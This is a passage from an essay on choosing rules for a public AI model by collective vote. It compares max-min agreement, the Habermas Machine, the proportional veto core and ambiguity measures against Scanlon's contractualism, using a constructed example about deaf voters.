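If the organisers ask for a slate of one statement, that statement has to represent all 100 people. The process then makes a single generative query with $r = 100$, which returns the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible. BJR requires very little in this case, because all 100 people would have to join a valid complaint. The query goes well beyond that requirement and comes much closer to Scanlon's test.

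Suppose the voters rate S1 and S4 from 0 to 6. The four deaf voters give S1 a 0, and the other 96 give it a 6. Eighty-eight voters give S4 a 5, and the remaining 12, who would rather not have to ask for speech, give it a 3.

| $r$ | $r$-th highest rating of S1 | $r$-th highest rating of S4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 96 | 6 | 3 |
| 97 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |

For every $r$ up to 96, the query selects S1. From 97 on, it selects S4, because it must count at least one deaf voter. Max-min agreement gave the opposite result, because the deaf voters were a small part of both groups.

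The connection with Scanlon's 1998 test is exact if a rating measures the strength of a person's objection, with a minus sign. Put $u_i(P)=-b_i(P)$, where $b_i(P)$ is the strength of person $i$'s objection to principle $P$. Then

$$\max_P\min_i u_i(P)=-\min_P\max_i b_i(P)$$

so the statement with the highest lowest rating is also the principle whose strongest individual objection is weakest. No one could reasonably reject it in favour of another option under consideration.

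The argument depends on whether the ratings can be interpreted this way. In the pilot, people rated how well a statement captured their views. Unless someone filters out opinions about other people, a voter who gives S2 a 0 because she dislikes other faiths would rule it out just as the deaf voters rule out S1.

The ratings also have to mean the same thing for everyone. Fish and colleagues write that the exact numbers hardly matter, because their process gives the same result after any change to the scale that preserves the order of the ratings, but this holds only if the change is the same for everyone. If one of the 12 voters who would rather not ask for speech gives S4 a 0 for a mere nuisance, S1 and S4 both have a lowest rating of 0, and the query can't distinguish that nuisance from exclusion from the service.

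*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* also argues for maximising the welfare of the worst-off person. Its method builds a statement piece by piece and derives each person's welfare from a language model that stands in for her. Comparing people's welfare therefore means comparing model outputs, and whoever builds the models has to justify placing those outputs on one scale.

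The 1998 test only requires knowing which of two people has the stronger objection. Scanlon's 2025 view lets other people's reasons balance an objection, so it requires more information than the lowest rating, which reflects only one person's position. When a rescuer can save either one stranger or a larger group, somebody dies in both cases. The lowest rating is therefore the same, and the query gives no basis for saving more people.

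The result also depends on which statements people rate. If everyone gives "be fair" a 4, it beats S4, although it leaves open how the assistant should answer. The pilot prompted GPT-4o to leave out anything on which people fundamentally disagreed. A closer test would admit only statements that settle the question. It would also include ratings from people in every affected position, because S1 wins for every value of $r$ if no deaf person takes part.

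Maximising the lowest rating also means that one participant, through carelessness or hostility, can defeat a statement that everyone else accepts by rating it 0. The proportional veto core limits this power by making a coalition's ability to block a statement depend on the coalition's size.

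## Single statements that no coalition can block

The argument for applying the proportional veto core to machine-written text starts from a criticism of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes one statement for a whole group to endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Unlike a Polis vote, the system collects people's reasons, because participants write out their opinions and criticisms.

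### How the Habermas Machine works

About five people at a time consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to one another. Each privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons, and the system proposes several group statements. The participants rank these and write criticisms of the winner. The system then writes revised statements based on the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner, and the participants rank those too. One question takes about 15 minutes.

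The system contains two language models, both fine-tuned versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla. The first writes 16 candidate statements. The second, called a reward model, uses each participant's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. A voting method called the Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings and picks one winner. The system repeats this process to get a few winners, which are the only statements participants see. Participants then rank these statements, and the same rule combines their rankings.

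### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups and choosing one member of each to write statements for the others. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The mediators had training and a financial incentive, but they were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

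In three sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised in response to their criticisms over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment, participants wrote criticisms that one version of the system never received, and they ranked that version's statements lower, so the work they had put in doesn't fully explain the preference.

Opinions also converged. If 80% of a group agree with a position and 20% disagree, the group's agreement score is 60 points. This score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people demographically representative of the UK. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

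To check whether minorities had any influence, the researchers used a model that turns text into lists of numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so writing criticisms gave minorities more influence than their size alone would have. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The weights show only where a statement falls between two sides, not whether it answers the most serious objection.

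### What an endorsement means

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if they don't share the view it expresses. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) goes further and argues that participants' rankings can't show whether they reasoned their way to common ground or the model merely found wording that everyone could tolerate. The groups that only read opinions partly answer this by showing that mediation changed people's views, but they don't show that it did so by giving people better reasons.

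*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports another criticism, by Volpe (2025), that Habermas himself did not treat consensus as the goal of deliberation. A contractualist cares mainly about what happens to objections. A deaf participant might endorse a tactful statement in favour of S1, the voice-only rule, and still be unable to use the service.

Her opinion could also get lost before anyone votes. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that the reward model may misread people who struggle to express their views or who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or another language. This could include deaf people whose first language is a sign language. They suggest letting participants see and correct the model's predictions. They also note that the original system had no special mechanism to make the candidate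 statements diverse, so a minority's preferred statement may not be among the 16.

Larger groups bring other difficulties. The 2026 paper warns that a system that seeks endorsement from thousands of people may produce short, bland statements. Vagueness may not win much extra support, however. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found no broader support for more ambiguous statements in two large public discussions. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people also have to read, write and come back for each round.

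One proposal is to find common ground at small tables first and then between them. If the 100 voters in the constructed example sat at 20 tables of five, at least 16 tables would have no deaf member. A deaf voter's criticism could change the statement at her own table, but people at most of the other tables would choose their statements without reading it.

### How a slight majority can win

The Schulze rule compares statements two at a time. A statement beats another if more voters rank it higher, and a statement that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rule then scores each chain of victories by its narrowest victory.

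All 96 hearing voters in the example rated S1 above S4, the rule of text with voice on request, so S1 beats S4 by 96 votes to 4. S1 would also win with a 51 to 49 split, even if the 51 hardly cared and the 49 could not use the service. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that a majoritarian rule like this may be the wrong tool for finding common ground. Minorities did have influence on average in the DeepMind experiments, but Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every group.

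DeepMind's researchers had good reason to choose the Schulze rule. Language models often write several versions of the same statement, which would split their supporters' votes under many voting rules. With the Schulze rule, adding identical copies of a statement does not change whether that statement or a different one wins.

Chooi and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable. If 51 out of 100 voters slightly prefer the insult, it wins, because the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one would.

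The system could instead measure how strongly people feel. In a predecessor of the Habermas Machine, researchers tried several ways of combining preferences, including one that considered only the most dissenting participant, much like choosing the statement with the highest minimum rating. Tessler and colleagues object that measuring strength this way assumes we can compare it between people, and that participants could gain by exaggerating. Rankings avoid both problems, but they don't show how strongly a person prefers one statement to another.

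### The proportional veto core

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a different way to use rankings in 1981. Roughly speaking, a coalition with 30% of the voters should be able to rule out 30% of the options. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) gives the exact condition. With $n$ voters and $m$ statements, a coalition $T$ blocks a statement $c$ if its members all rank some set of statements $S$ above $c$ and the set is large enough to satisfy

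$$\frac{|T|}{n}>1-\frac{|S|}{m}$$

Any statement that escapes every such block belongs to the proportional veto core.

Suppose there are 100 voters and ten statements. To block a statement $c$, the members of a coalition of 30 must all prefer more than 70% of the statements to $c$, which means at least eight. A coalition of 51 needs five, and all 100 voters need only one, so the core never contains a statement if everyone prefers the same other statement to it.

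The members of a coalition must all prefer the same set $S$. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows why with an example in which one voter ranks three options $a, b, c$ and another ranks them $c, b, a$. Each voter alone can block her last choice, which leaves $b$. If the two could use different sets, they could also block $b$ together, because each prefers another option to it, and no option would be left. Requiring a shared set prevents this, so $b$ survives as the compromise.

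Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option, as *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) notes. Other researchers have applied it to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel, according to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026).

### When there are unlimited statements

A language model can write any number of statements, so there is no total $m$ to divide by. Chooi and colleagues instead measure a set of statements by how often a generator, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, produces statements in that set. Their generative query is a random draw from the generator, which is much easier than finding the best statement for a group, as Fish and colleagues' process requires.

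Write $\mu(S)$ for the probability that a draw falls in the set $S$. A coalition $T$ now blocks a statement if all its members prefer everything in $S$ to that statement and

$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that makes blocking harder.

Without a tolerance, the core can be empty. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3, ... without end, each is half as likely as the one before, and everyone prefers higher numbers. All the voters together can then block any statement by pointing to the next one. With a positive $\varepsilon$, the unblocked statements always make up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the generator's output.

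The critical $\varepsilon$ of a statement is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition blocks it. It follows from the definition that this equals

$$\max\Big(0,\ \max_{T,S}\Big[\frac{|T|}{n}+\mu(S)-1\Big]\Big)$$

where $T$ and $S$ range over all coalitions and the sets they prefer to the statement. If 40 of 100 voters all prefer the same 75% of the output to a statement, its critical $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.40 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.15. A value of 0 is the best possible.

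A hundred voters can form $2^{100}$ coalitions, far too many to check one by one. For a finite list of statements, Chooi and colleagues avoid this by turning the calculation into a standard network flow problem, which a computer can solve quickly.

### Letting voters remove statements

The algorithm for finding an unblocked statement draws statements from the generator, picks a voter at random and removes the statement that this voter likes least. It repeats the last two steps until one statement is left, and it may pick the same voter more than once.

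For example, suppose the algorithm starts with 20 statements and makes 19 removals, five of them by members of some coalition. Each of the five removed a statement she liked less than the eventual winner, because the winner was still available at the time. A set of statements that the whole coalition prefers to the winner therefore can't include any of those five or the winner itself. That set can contain at most 14 of the 20 statements, or 70%. To block the winner, the coalition would need it to contain more than 1 − 5/19, or about 74%.

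This proves that the winner is safe among the voters and statements in the sample. The sample must be large enough for the winner to be safe in the whole population too. The required numbers of statements and removals grow with the square of $1/\varepsilon$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples both. Neither depends on the number of voters. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm could do fundamentally better in the worst case.

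Generating an unblocked statement takes far fewer draws than identifying one. With a tolerance of 0.1, about 30 draws are enough to include an unblocked statement with 95% probability, but the formula in the proof requires about 10,800 to identify one with the same confidence. With a tolerance of 0.01, the formula requires nearly 1.5 million.

No resident could pick her least favourite out of 10,800 statements. The researchers show that she could instead compare two at a time, but she would need up to 10,799 comparisons. In practice, a model would have to predict most of the answers, which carries the same risk of misreading people as the Habermas Machine.

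### Tests with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on simulated preferences. For each run, they drew 100 fictional adults from a set of personas with details such as age, occupation and political views. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote a statement for each persona and ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. Each voting rule could use only 20 voters and 20 statements, but the researchers calculated the critical $\varepsilon$ of its winner using all 100 voters and all 100 statements.

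The average critical $\varepsilon$ on three of the six topics was:

| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0063 | 0.0086 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0142 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0108 |

Veto by consumption, like the removal algorithm, always picks from the core of its sample. The Borda count gives each statement points for its position in every ranking. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first-place rankings, and plurality picks the one with the most. On these three topics, plurality did worse than choosing at random.

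The Schulze rule's averages are about ten times as high as those of veto by consumption, but still small. Its rare failures are more worrying. On abortion, its critical $\varepsilon$ at the 99th percentile was 0.14, compared with 0.016 for veto by consumption. A group that used the Schulze rule would usually get an acceptable result, but could not count on one every time.

The set-up probably made the task easier than it would be in practice, because the prompt told every persona to write a bridging statement and few of the statements were extreme. Even a random statement had an average critical $\varepsilon$ of about 0.01 on five of the six topics. Models that had to rank 100 statements at once often gave nearly the same order for very different personas, so the researchers had the model repeatedly pick the top ten and bottom ten instead. They found the same ordering of the standard voting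 rules in rankings by real people, including data from the Habermas Machine.

They also asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement directly. This worked well for a mixed population, but much less well when all the personas were conservative. In the conservative population, the model's statement on abortion had an average critical $\varepsilon$ of 0.28 when the model was given only the topic and 0.11 when it was given descriptions of the 20 sampled voters, compared with 0.001 for veto by consumption. The model evidently did not adapt its version of a reasonable middle position enough to this population.

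### Four voters against S1

We can apply the proportional veto core to the constructed vote, with $\varepsilon=0$. The four deaf voters are 4% of the 100, so they block S1 only if they all prefer more than 96% of the generator's output to it. Suppose they prefer any rule that isn't voice-only to any rule that is, and are indifferent between voice-only rules.

If the generator produces voice-only rules 2% of the time, the four voters prefer the other 98% of rules to S1 and can block it. If it produces voice-only rules 25% of the time, the four voters prefer only 75% of rules to S1, so they cannot block it without at least 22 allies who ranked the rules the same way.

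In both cases, the deaf voters lose the same service and have the same reason to object. Whether they can veto the rule depends on the size of their coalition and how often the generator produces the rule, not on the strength of their objection. Four people who merely disliked the assistant's voice would have the same power.

The method can also block a rule that no one could reasonably reject. Thirty members of group B did not agree with S2, the rule of equal help for users of every religion. If such rules make up 20% of the output and these 30 voters prefer the other 80%, they block S2, because 80% is more than the 70% they need.

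A positive tolerance weakens small coalitions further. At $\varepsilon=0.04$, four voters out of 100 could never block anything, because they would have to prefer more than 100% of the output. Even in the favourable case, where voice-only rules make up 2% of the output, S1 has a critical $\varepsilon$ of only 0.02, so the public body would need a smaller tolerance to exclude it. If the algorithm starts with a small sample of 20 statements, there is also a 46% chance that it never picks a deaf voter.

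### Who chooses the generator

Chooi and colleagues agree that the choice of generator is crucial and say it must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They see its influence partly as an advantage. In the example with one insulting statement and 99 neutral ones, the generator rarely produces the insult, so any minority with more than 1% of the voters can block it if its members prefer all the neutral statements.

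They also point out that ordinary voting rules have the same problem. Treating every option alike means choosing to give them all the same weight, which can be a bad choice when the options are unlimited, because most of them may be irrelevant to everyone.

One suggestion is to use a base model, a language model not yet trained to be an assistant, since base models seem to be more politically moderate. Another is to pick a voter at random and have a model write from that person's point of view, as in the experiments. A third is to give each voter the same total utility to divide among the statements, and to make statements with more utility more likely. It then takes a larger coalition to block a rule that people like more.

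The third suggestion would make things worse for the deaf voters. If each of the 96 hearing voters puts half of her utility on voice-only rules, those rules make up 48% of the distribution, and blocking them takes at least 49 voters. Because everyone has the same total utility, a deaf voter can't show that she has more to lose than the others.

In *k-Approval Veto*, a statement's weight depends on how many voters place it among their top $k$. If $k$ is 1 and 96 of 100 people rank S1 first, S1 has 96% of the weight, and only a coalition of more than 96 could block it. If $k$ equals the number of statements, all statements have the same weight and the result is Moulin's core. *Regularizing the Veto Core* describes the choice of $k$ as a trade-off between majority power and minority protection.

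Whoever runs the generator could also protect a favourite rule by having it write many versions of that rule, although exact copies would make no difference under the Schulze rule. Requiring a "broadly acceptable" generator doesn't fully solve this, because 96 hearing voters might be happy with one that produces mostly voice-only rules. The deaf voters could object to that generator for the same reason they object to S1, and someone would have to judge their objection before voting started.

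### Coalitions that nobody named

Despite these limits, the proportional veto core covers every possible coalition, while GAC and max-min agreement protect only the groups on a list, whether an algorithm finds the groups or the organisers choose them. The deaf voters are split between groups A and B, but they can still block S1 when voice-only rules are rare. They don't have to identify themselves or find one another, and the organisers don't have to foresee that hearing will matter. BJR also covers coalitions that nobody named, but it gives them a statement of their own on a slate, while the veto core limits which single statement can be chosen for everyone.

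Voters also rank S1 against S4 directly, so the result reflects a comparison between rival rules, which separate yes-or-no votes can't provide.

Smaller coalitions have less power to block, and with any positive tolerance there is always some statement that no coalition can block. Covering so many coalitions therefore doesn't lead to the deadlock that the peacebuilders' organisers feared from using many subgroups.

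## Where acceptance and reasonable rejection come apart

A public body could protect its four deaf voters by adopting a rule only if every voter agrees with it. In the constructed vote, S1 (voice only) would then fail, but so would S2 (equal help for users of every religion), S3 ("be fair") and S4 (text, with voice on request), because at least one person disagreed with each.

A false pass is a statement that passes a vote-based test although someone could reasonably reject it, such as S1 under GAC and max-min agreement. A false failure is a statement that fails the test although no one could reasonably reject it, and S2 appears to be one. Raising the threshold usually means fewer false passes and more false failures. Some false passes would remain even if the test required a unanimous vote, because people sometimes agree to rules they have good reason to reject, and some of the people affected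 have no vote.

### People who have adjusted to a bad position

Suppose a deaf woman has dealt with every public office through her hearing sister for 30 years. It no longer occurs to her to want to handle her own affairs, and she votes for S1 because her sister will make the call anyway. She doesn't notice that she has an objection, unlike a self-sacrificing person, who gives one up for the sake of others. If the other three deaf voters have similar arrangements, S1 gets 100% in both groups.

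Philosophers call wishes like hers adaptive preferences. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* says that in the typical case, people scale back their desires to what is probable or at least possible. The political theorist Jon Elster introduced the term and compared such people to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster considers these preferences irrational because people form them through an unconscious process.

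The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry instead that deprived people may be content with very little, so their contentment is a poor guide to how well their lives are going. Nussbaum therefore starts from a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she admits that this list goes against many women's apparent preferences about their own lives. To limit the paternalism, she makes having these capabilities the political goal, whether or not people use them. S4 works the same way, since the woman could write to the office herself but could also go on asking her sister.

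The philosopher Serene Khader worries about outsiders making this diagnosis. In *Adaptive Preferences*, she argues that if we define such preferences as failures of autonomy, we are especially likely to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes the definition from her book on the subject. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and we believe she might change it if she examined it and lived in better conditions.

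Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and each could affect how organisers interpret a vote for S1:

- They treat a choice between bad options as what the person wants overall. A deaf voter may support S1 only because she expects that the alternative is no assistant at all.
- They overlook a trade-off that someone's circumstances force on her. In Khader's example, a woman risks exposure to HIV because refusing her husband could cost her her income and physical safety. A deaf voter might similarly support S1 to avoid trouble with an office that pays her benefits.
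- They mistake an unfamiliar way of life for deprivation. A deaf resident who would rather visit the office with an interpreter than type to a machine may simply like dealing with people.

The reviewer finds this list illuminating but doubts the definition. If a woman chooses sensibly under bad conditions, nothing is wrong with her preference, so it is unclear why it should be called adaptive. The public may not distinguish such choices from adaptive preferences either. *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* surveyed people about a woman who endures domestic violence and found that they often attributed adaptive attitudes to her, though some theorists argue that accepting abuse can be a sound response to the available options.

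The best argument for counting the deaf woman's vote is that organisers who are allowed to set aside a yes vote because the voter has "adapted" could set aside any yes vote they dislike. Khader (2009) concludes in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good, so the organisers also have no neutral way to decide which votes to discount.

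Scanlon's standard avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require anyone to diagnose the woman's state of mind. Her reason for wanting to deal with the office herself is generic, and she has it whether or not she feels it. But somebody else has to describe that reason for her, and can make any of the mistakes on Khader's list. Khader's remedy is to deliberate with the people concerned. The public body could give the woman a text service for a month and then ask her again. If she changed her vote, her first yes would have been weak evidence, and if she didn't, the organisers should consider whether they had misunderstood her.

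### People who misjudge what a rule will do

Voters may also accept a rule because they imagine it being applied only once. Scanlon quotes Parfit on acts of pollution that each shorten other people's lives by less than a minute. Each act seems trivial, but half a million acts that each took one minute from a person's life would shorten it by almost a year.

The burden of a rule for an assistant can add up in the same way. Suppose the assistant requires users to prove their identity before every answer, which takes two minutes. A resident who needs two answers a year spends only four minutes on this. Someone who needs an answer every day because of a disability spends about 12 hours a year. If most voters rarely need answers, and the people who need them daily haven't tried the service yet, the rule could pass easily.

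With AI models, the effect of a rule also depends on which system applies it. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues in which different systems applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, even a voter who had studied every rule could not have known which result she was voting for.

Trials and examples of a model's behaviour would certainly help voters. One could argue that such information would solve the problem, because Scanlon's agreement is an informed one and these votes fail to meet his conditions. But a yes or no vote doesn't show what the voter expected a rule to do, so others can't check that expectation later and correct it. People who weigh objections also have to predict what a rule will do and can get it wrong, but others can check and correct their predictions if they are written down.

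Even fully informed voters do not know which of them will be unlucky, so at best their votes show what they think of their prospects. If they cared only about their own prospects, they could all accept the health policy in Suikkanen's example, which forces a few random people into dangerous experiments. Defenders of comparing outcomes believe the victims could still reasonably reject the policy. If so, the unanimous vote would be a false pass even though nobody had made a mistake. A hearing resident who votes for S1 and loses her hearing ten years later is in a similar position to the victims.

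### People who are affected but have no vote

If none of the 100 voters were deaf, S1 could pass unanimously without anyone having adapted or misjudged anything. This is unlikely if 4% of residents are deaf, because a random sample of 100 would include no deaf people only about 1.7% of the time. Samples are much more likely to miss people with rarer needs. Suppose one resident in 1,000 can neither read nor manage to ask for speech. She has a strong objection to S4, which has looked like the better rule so far, but a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of including nobody like her. The body would need to sample almost 3,000 residents to have a 95% chance of including even one.

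Organisers rarely draw a random sample of everyone a rule will affect. Huang and colleagues surveyed US adults, although people in other countries also use Anthropic's models. Some affected people cannot take part, however large the sample. If the public body signs a 20-year contract for a voice-only system, it also decides for residents who are infants now or not yet born, and Scanlon's test includes them.

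A disability organisation could vote on behalf of people who are absent, or a language model could simulate them. But one more vote out of 101 would make almost no difference to the score. The proxy could do much more by explaining what the rule would do to the resident, because in Scanlon's theory one good objection can be enough to reject a rule, whoever states it. Simulation can also make it look as if officials have consulted people when they haven't, a risk that Dong and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

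Contractualism also has difficulties with some absent parties. Suikkanen lists our obligations to animals and to cognitively impaired people among the theory's traditional problems. If every voter accepts a rule that harms either group, we may well think the vote reached the wrong result, but it is less clear that Scanlon's formula explains why.

### Wording that each side reads in its own way

Opposed groups may agree on S3, "be fair", only because each has a different rule in mind. Some voters may think a fair assistant treats everyone identically, which would allow it to answer everyone by voice. Others may think a fair assistant is one that everyone can use. A deaf resident could reasonably reject the first rule but not the second, yet both groups count towards the 95%.

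Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by about one percentage point, and the wording of the question left doubt about what a yes vote would have authorised. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether such a question is clear enough before a province holds the vote.

Konya and colleagues warned in 2025 that opposed sides agree more easily on abstract statements. Three of the researchers on that project later helped test the idea with Dong and colleagues. They hypothesized that ambiguous wording makes agreement easier by postponing the disagreement until someone has to apply the rule.

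To test this, the researchers needed a measure of ambiguity, which they call DELTA. They take a rule and a set of concrete cases, and ask a varied group of raters whether the rule permits each case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers "permits" and "does not prohibit" gets a value of 1 for that case, and one who gives the opposite answers gets 0. Someone who thinks the rule neither permits nor prohibits the case gets 0.5. If $\bar x_j$ is the average value for case $j$ and there are $m$ cases, the ambiguity of the rule is

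$$\text{DELTA}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}4\,\bar x_j(1-\bar x_j)$$

The score is 0 if everyone agrees about every case and 1 if opinion is evenly split on every case. For example, suppose the assistant spends twice as long with residents who have trouble reading. If 50 of the 100 voters think "be fair" permits this and 50 think it prohibits it, the case scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If the split is 80 to 20, it scores 0.64. For S4, an assistant replying in text to someone who hasn't asked for speech would score 0, because everyone can see that the rule permits it.

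Dong and colleagues used language models to write the cases and simulate the raters. They compared the results with a study in which US adults judged how 20 university speech policies applied to 20 real controversies. Thirty people rated each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 would mean that both put the policies in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship.

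Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much less well. In one test, the researchers wrote ten policies that sounded vague but that all raters should apply in the same way, and ten that sounded precise but contained a disputed term. DELTA correctly ranked the first ten as less ambiguous, while the model's direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed this test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, so it doesn't show that DELTA would do well on a test designed to expose its own weaknesses.

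They then applied DELTA to four public conversations on Polis. For each statement, they compared its ambiguity with its max-min agreement across the two opinion groups that Polis had found. Their main analysis included only statements on which at least 20% of each group had responded:

| Conversation | Statements compared | Relationship between ambiguity and cross-group support |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Taiwan, 2015 | 63 | None found |
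| Production and consumption, Austria, 2022 | 126 | None found |
| Housing, Austria, 2022 | 91 | None found |
| Energy, Austria, 2022 | 133 | Possibly negative |

In the energy conversation, more ambiguous statements tended to get slightly less support from both groups, with a rank correlation between −0.14 and −0.30 for minimum response rates from 10% to 40%. The researchers consider this result only suggestive because it appeared in one of the four conversations. No conversation showed a stable positive relationship at any minimum response rate.

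Data from the Habermas Machine suggest the same thing. In groups that began with people on both sides of a question, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Ambiguous wording seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

These results count against the suspicion, but they don't rule it out. The researchers did not check the simulated raters against people for the Polis statements, all of which GPT-5 had translated from Chinese or German. Participants also chose what to submit, and the analysis didn't adjust for statement length or extreme language. A noisy measure also makes real relationships look weaker. If DELTA tracks human disagreement about as well here as it did for the speech policies, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about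 0.1, which is too small to detect reliably with 63 to 133 statements.

We therefore can't assume that S3 got its 95% because it is vague, or that a more precise version would do worse. But even if vagueness won S3 no votes, the public body can't tell from the 95% which version of fairness people accepted. To find out, it would have to ask members of both groups to apply S3 to cases, and compare the groups' answers. A single DELTA score isn't enough, because a case scores 1 both when the two groups give opposite answers and when each group is evenly split.

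The body could then revise the wording until people read it the same way. Dong and colleagues describe similar work by He and colleagues (2026), which repeatedly refines AI rules, much as government agencies do when they write regulations. But a clear rule can still be a bad one. For example, everybody understands "answer by voice only", so S1 would have a DELTA score close to 0.

### Groups that reject a rule from prejudice

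False failures start with people who reject a statement. Suppose the thirty members of group B who did not agree with S2 all think people of other religions deserve less help.

Cato Unbound's *The Religious Fundamentalist and Nonsectarian Liberalism* (2011) discusses a similar case, in which a religious fundamentalist objects to laws that forbid employers to discriminate by sex, race, religious affiliation or sexual orientation. He says the laws are illegitimate because he reasonably rejects the only principles that could justify them. The essay answers that the way he reaches his political judgements is not reasonable enough.

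A contractualist would look at the objection itself. Having to hire someone against his conscience might burden the fundamentalist's life, but his opinion of gay people does not. The contractualist would then compare that burden with the position of people who could be refused work anywhere because of who they are. The fundamentalist's objection would probably fail for an ordinary business, though he might have a good case for an exemption when a congregation hires a preacher. The members of group B have a weaker case than he does, because under S2 the assistant does the helping and they don't have to do anything.

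Voting doesn't involve this comparison. If a rule needs agreement from at least a share $t$ of every group, more than $1-t$ of any group's members can block it by withholding their agreement, whatever their reasons and however many other people support the rule. If $t$ is 85%, eight people in a group of 50 are enough. Under GAC, with 98% agreement in A and the public constitution's cut-off of 0.723, 14 people in B could block S2.

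Clustering can make this worse, because people with a shared ideology often vote alike on many statements. The 30 opponents of S2 could therefore form their own opinion group, which would lower S2's max-min agreement from 40% to zero. The deaf voters, who have a much better objection to S1, would remain split between A and B.

A defender of group assent could argue that imposing a rule on a hostile group is unwise because the group may refuse to cooperate. This could be a good reason to introduce S2 gradually or explain it better. But the argument depends on how much trouble the opponents could cause, and it gives users of other religions no reason to think they are owed less help.

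### Groups that hold out for a better deal

A group can also refuse a rule it has no objection to, in order to get a concession from others who need its agreement. Suppose the assistant would be worth 10 points to group A and 4 to group B, and neither group gets anything until both accept a set of rules. B could refuse until A gives up 5 points, perhaps as extra staff time for B's neighbourhoods. A would still be 5 points better off than with no assistant, so it might well agree. If A refused, a rule that benefits both groups would fail.

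In a Hobbesian theory, where people bargain for their own advantage, refusing a rule can be rational. Contractualism doesn't count that advantage as a reason to reject the rule because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it has people pursue their interests in ways they can justify to others.

Not every group that holds out is exploiting its position. If the deaf voters refused to approve any rules until the body promised text replies, they would be using the only power they had to get something the body owes them. Both groups are acting strategically, so we have to distinguish the two cases by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject what each group demands.

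Polis leaves limited room for this kind of bargaining because people vote separately on many statements and cannot negotiate over the result. The danger is greater when organised groups know the threshold and can coordinate, as the Telegram campaigns against Community Notes did. Organisers could hold a secret vote on a final text so that nobody can reopen negotiations, but this would also stop a group that had found a real flaw from getting the text changed.

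### Groups that reject a small burden

People can also cause a false failure by answering honestly and without prejudice. Twelve voters did not agree with S4 because they would rather not have to ask for speech. If those 12 formed their own group, S4 would have 100% agreement among the other 88 voters and none among the 12, so its max-min agreement would be zero.

Suppose that S1 and S4 are the only options. The 12 would still have to ask for speech under S4, but that would no longer give them a reason to reject it, since S1 would put a much heavier burden on the deaf voters.

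Voting on S4 alone doesn't encourage anyone to do this. The organisers could present S1 and S4 together, explain what each would mean for a deaf resident, and ask people which one they could justify to her. Some of the 12 would probably change their votes. The others could still vote for whatever suited them, and their votes would count in full toward the score.

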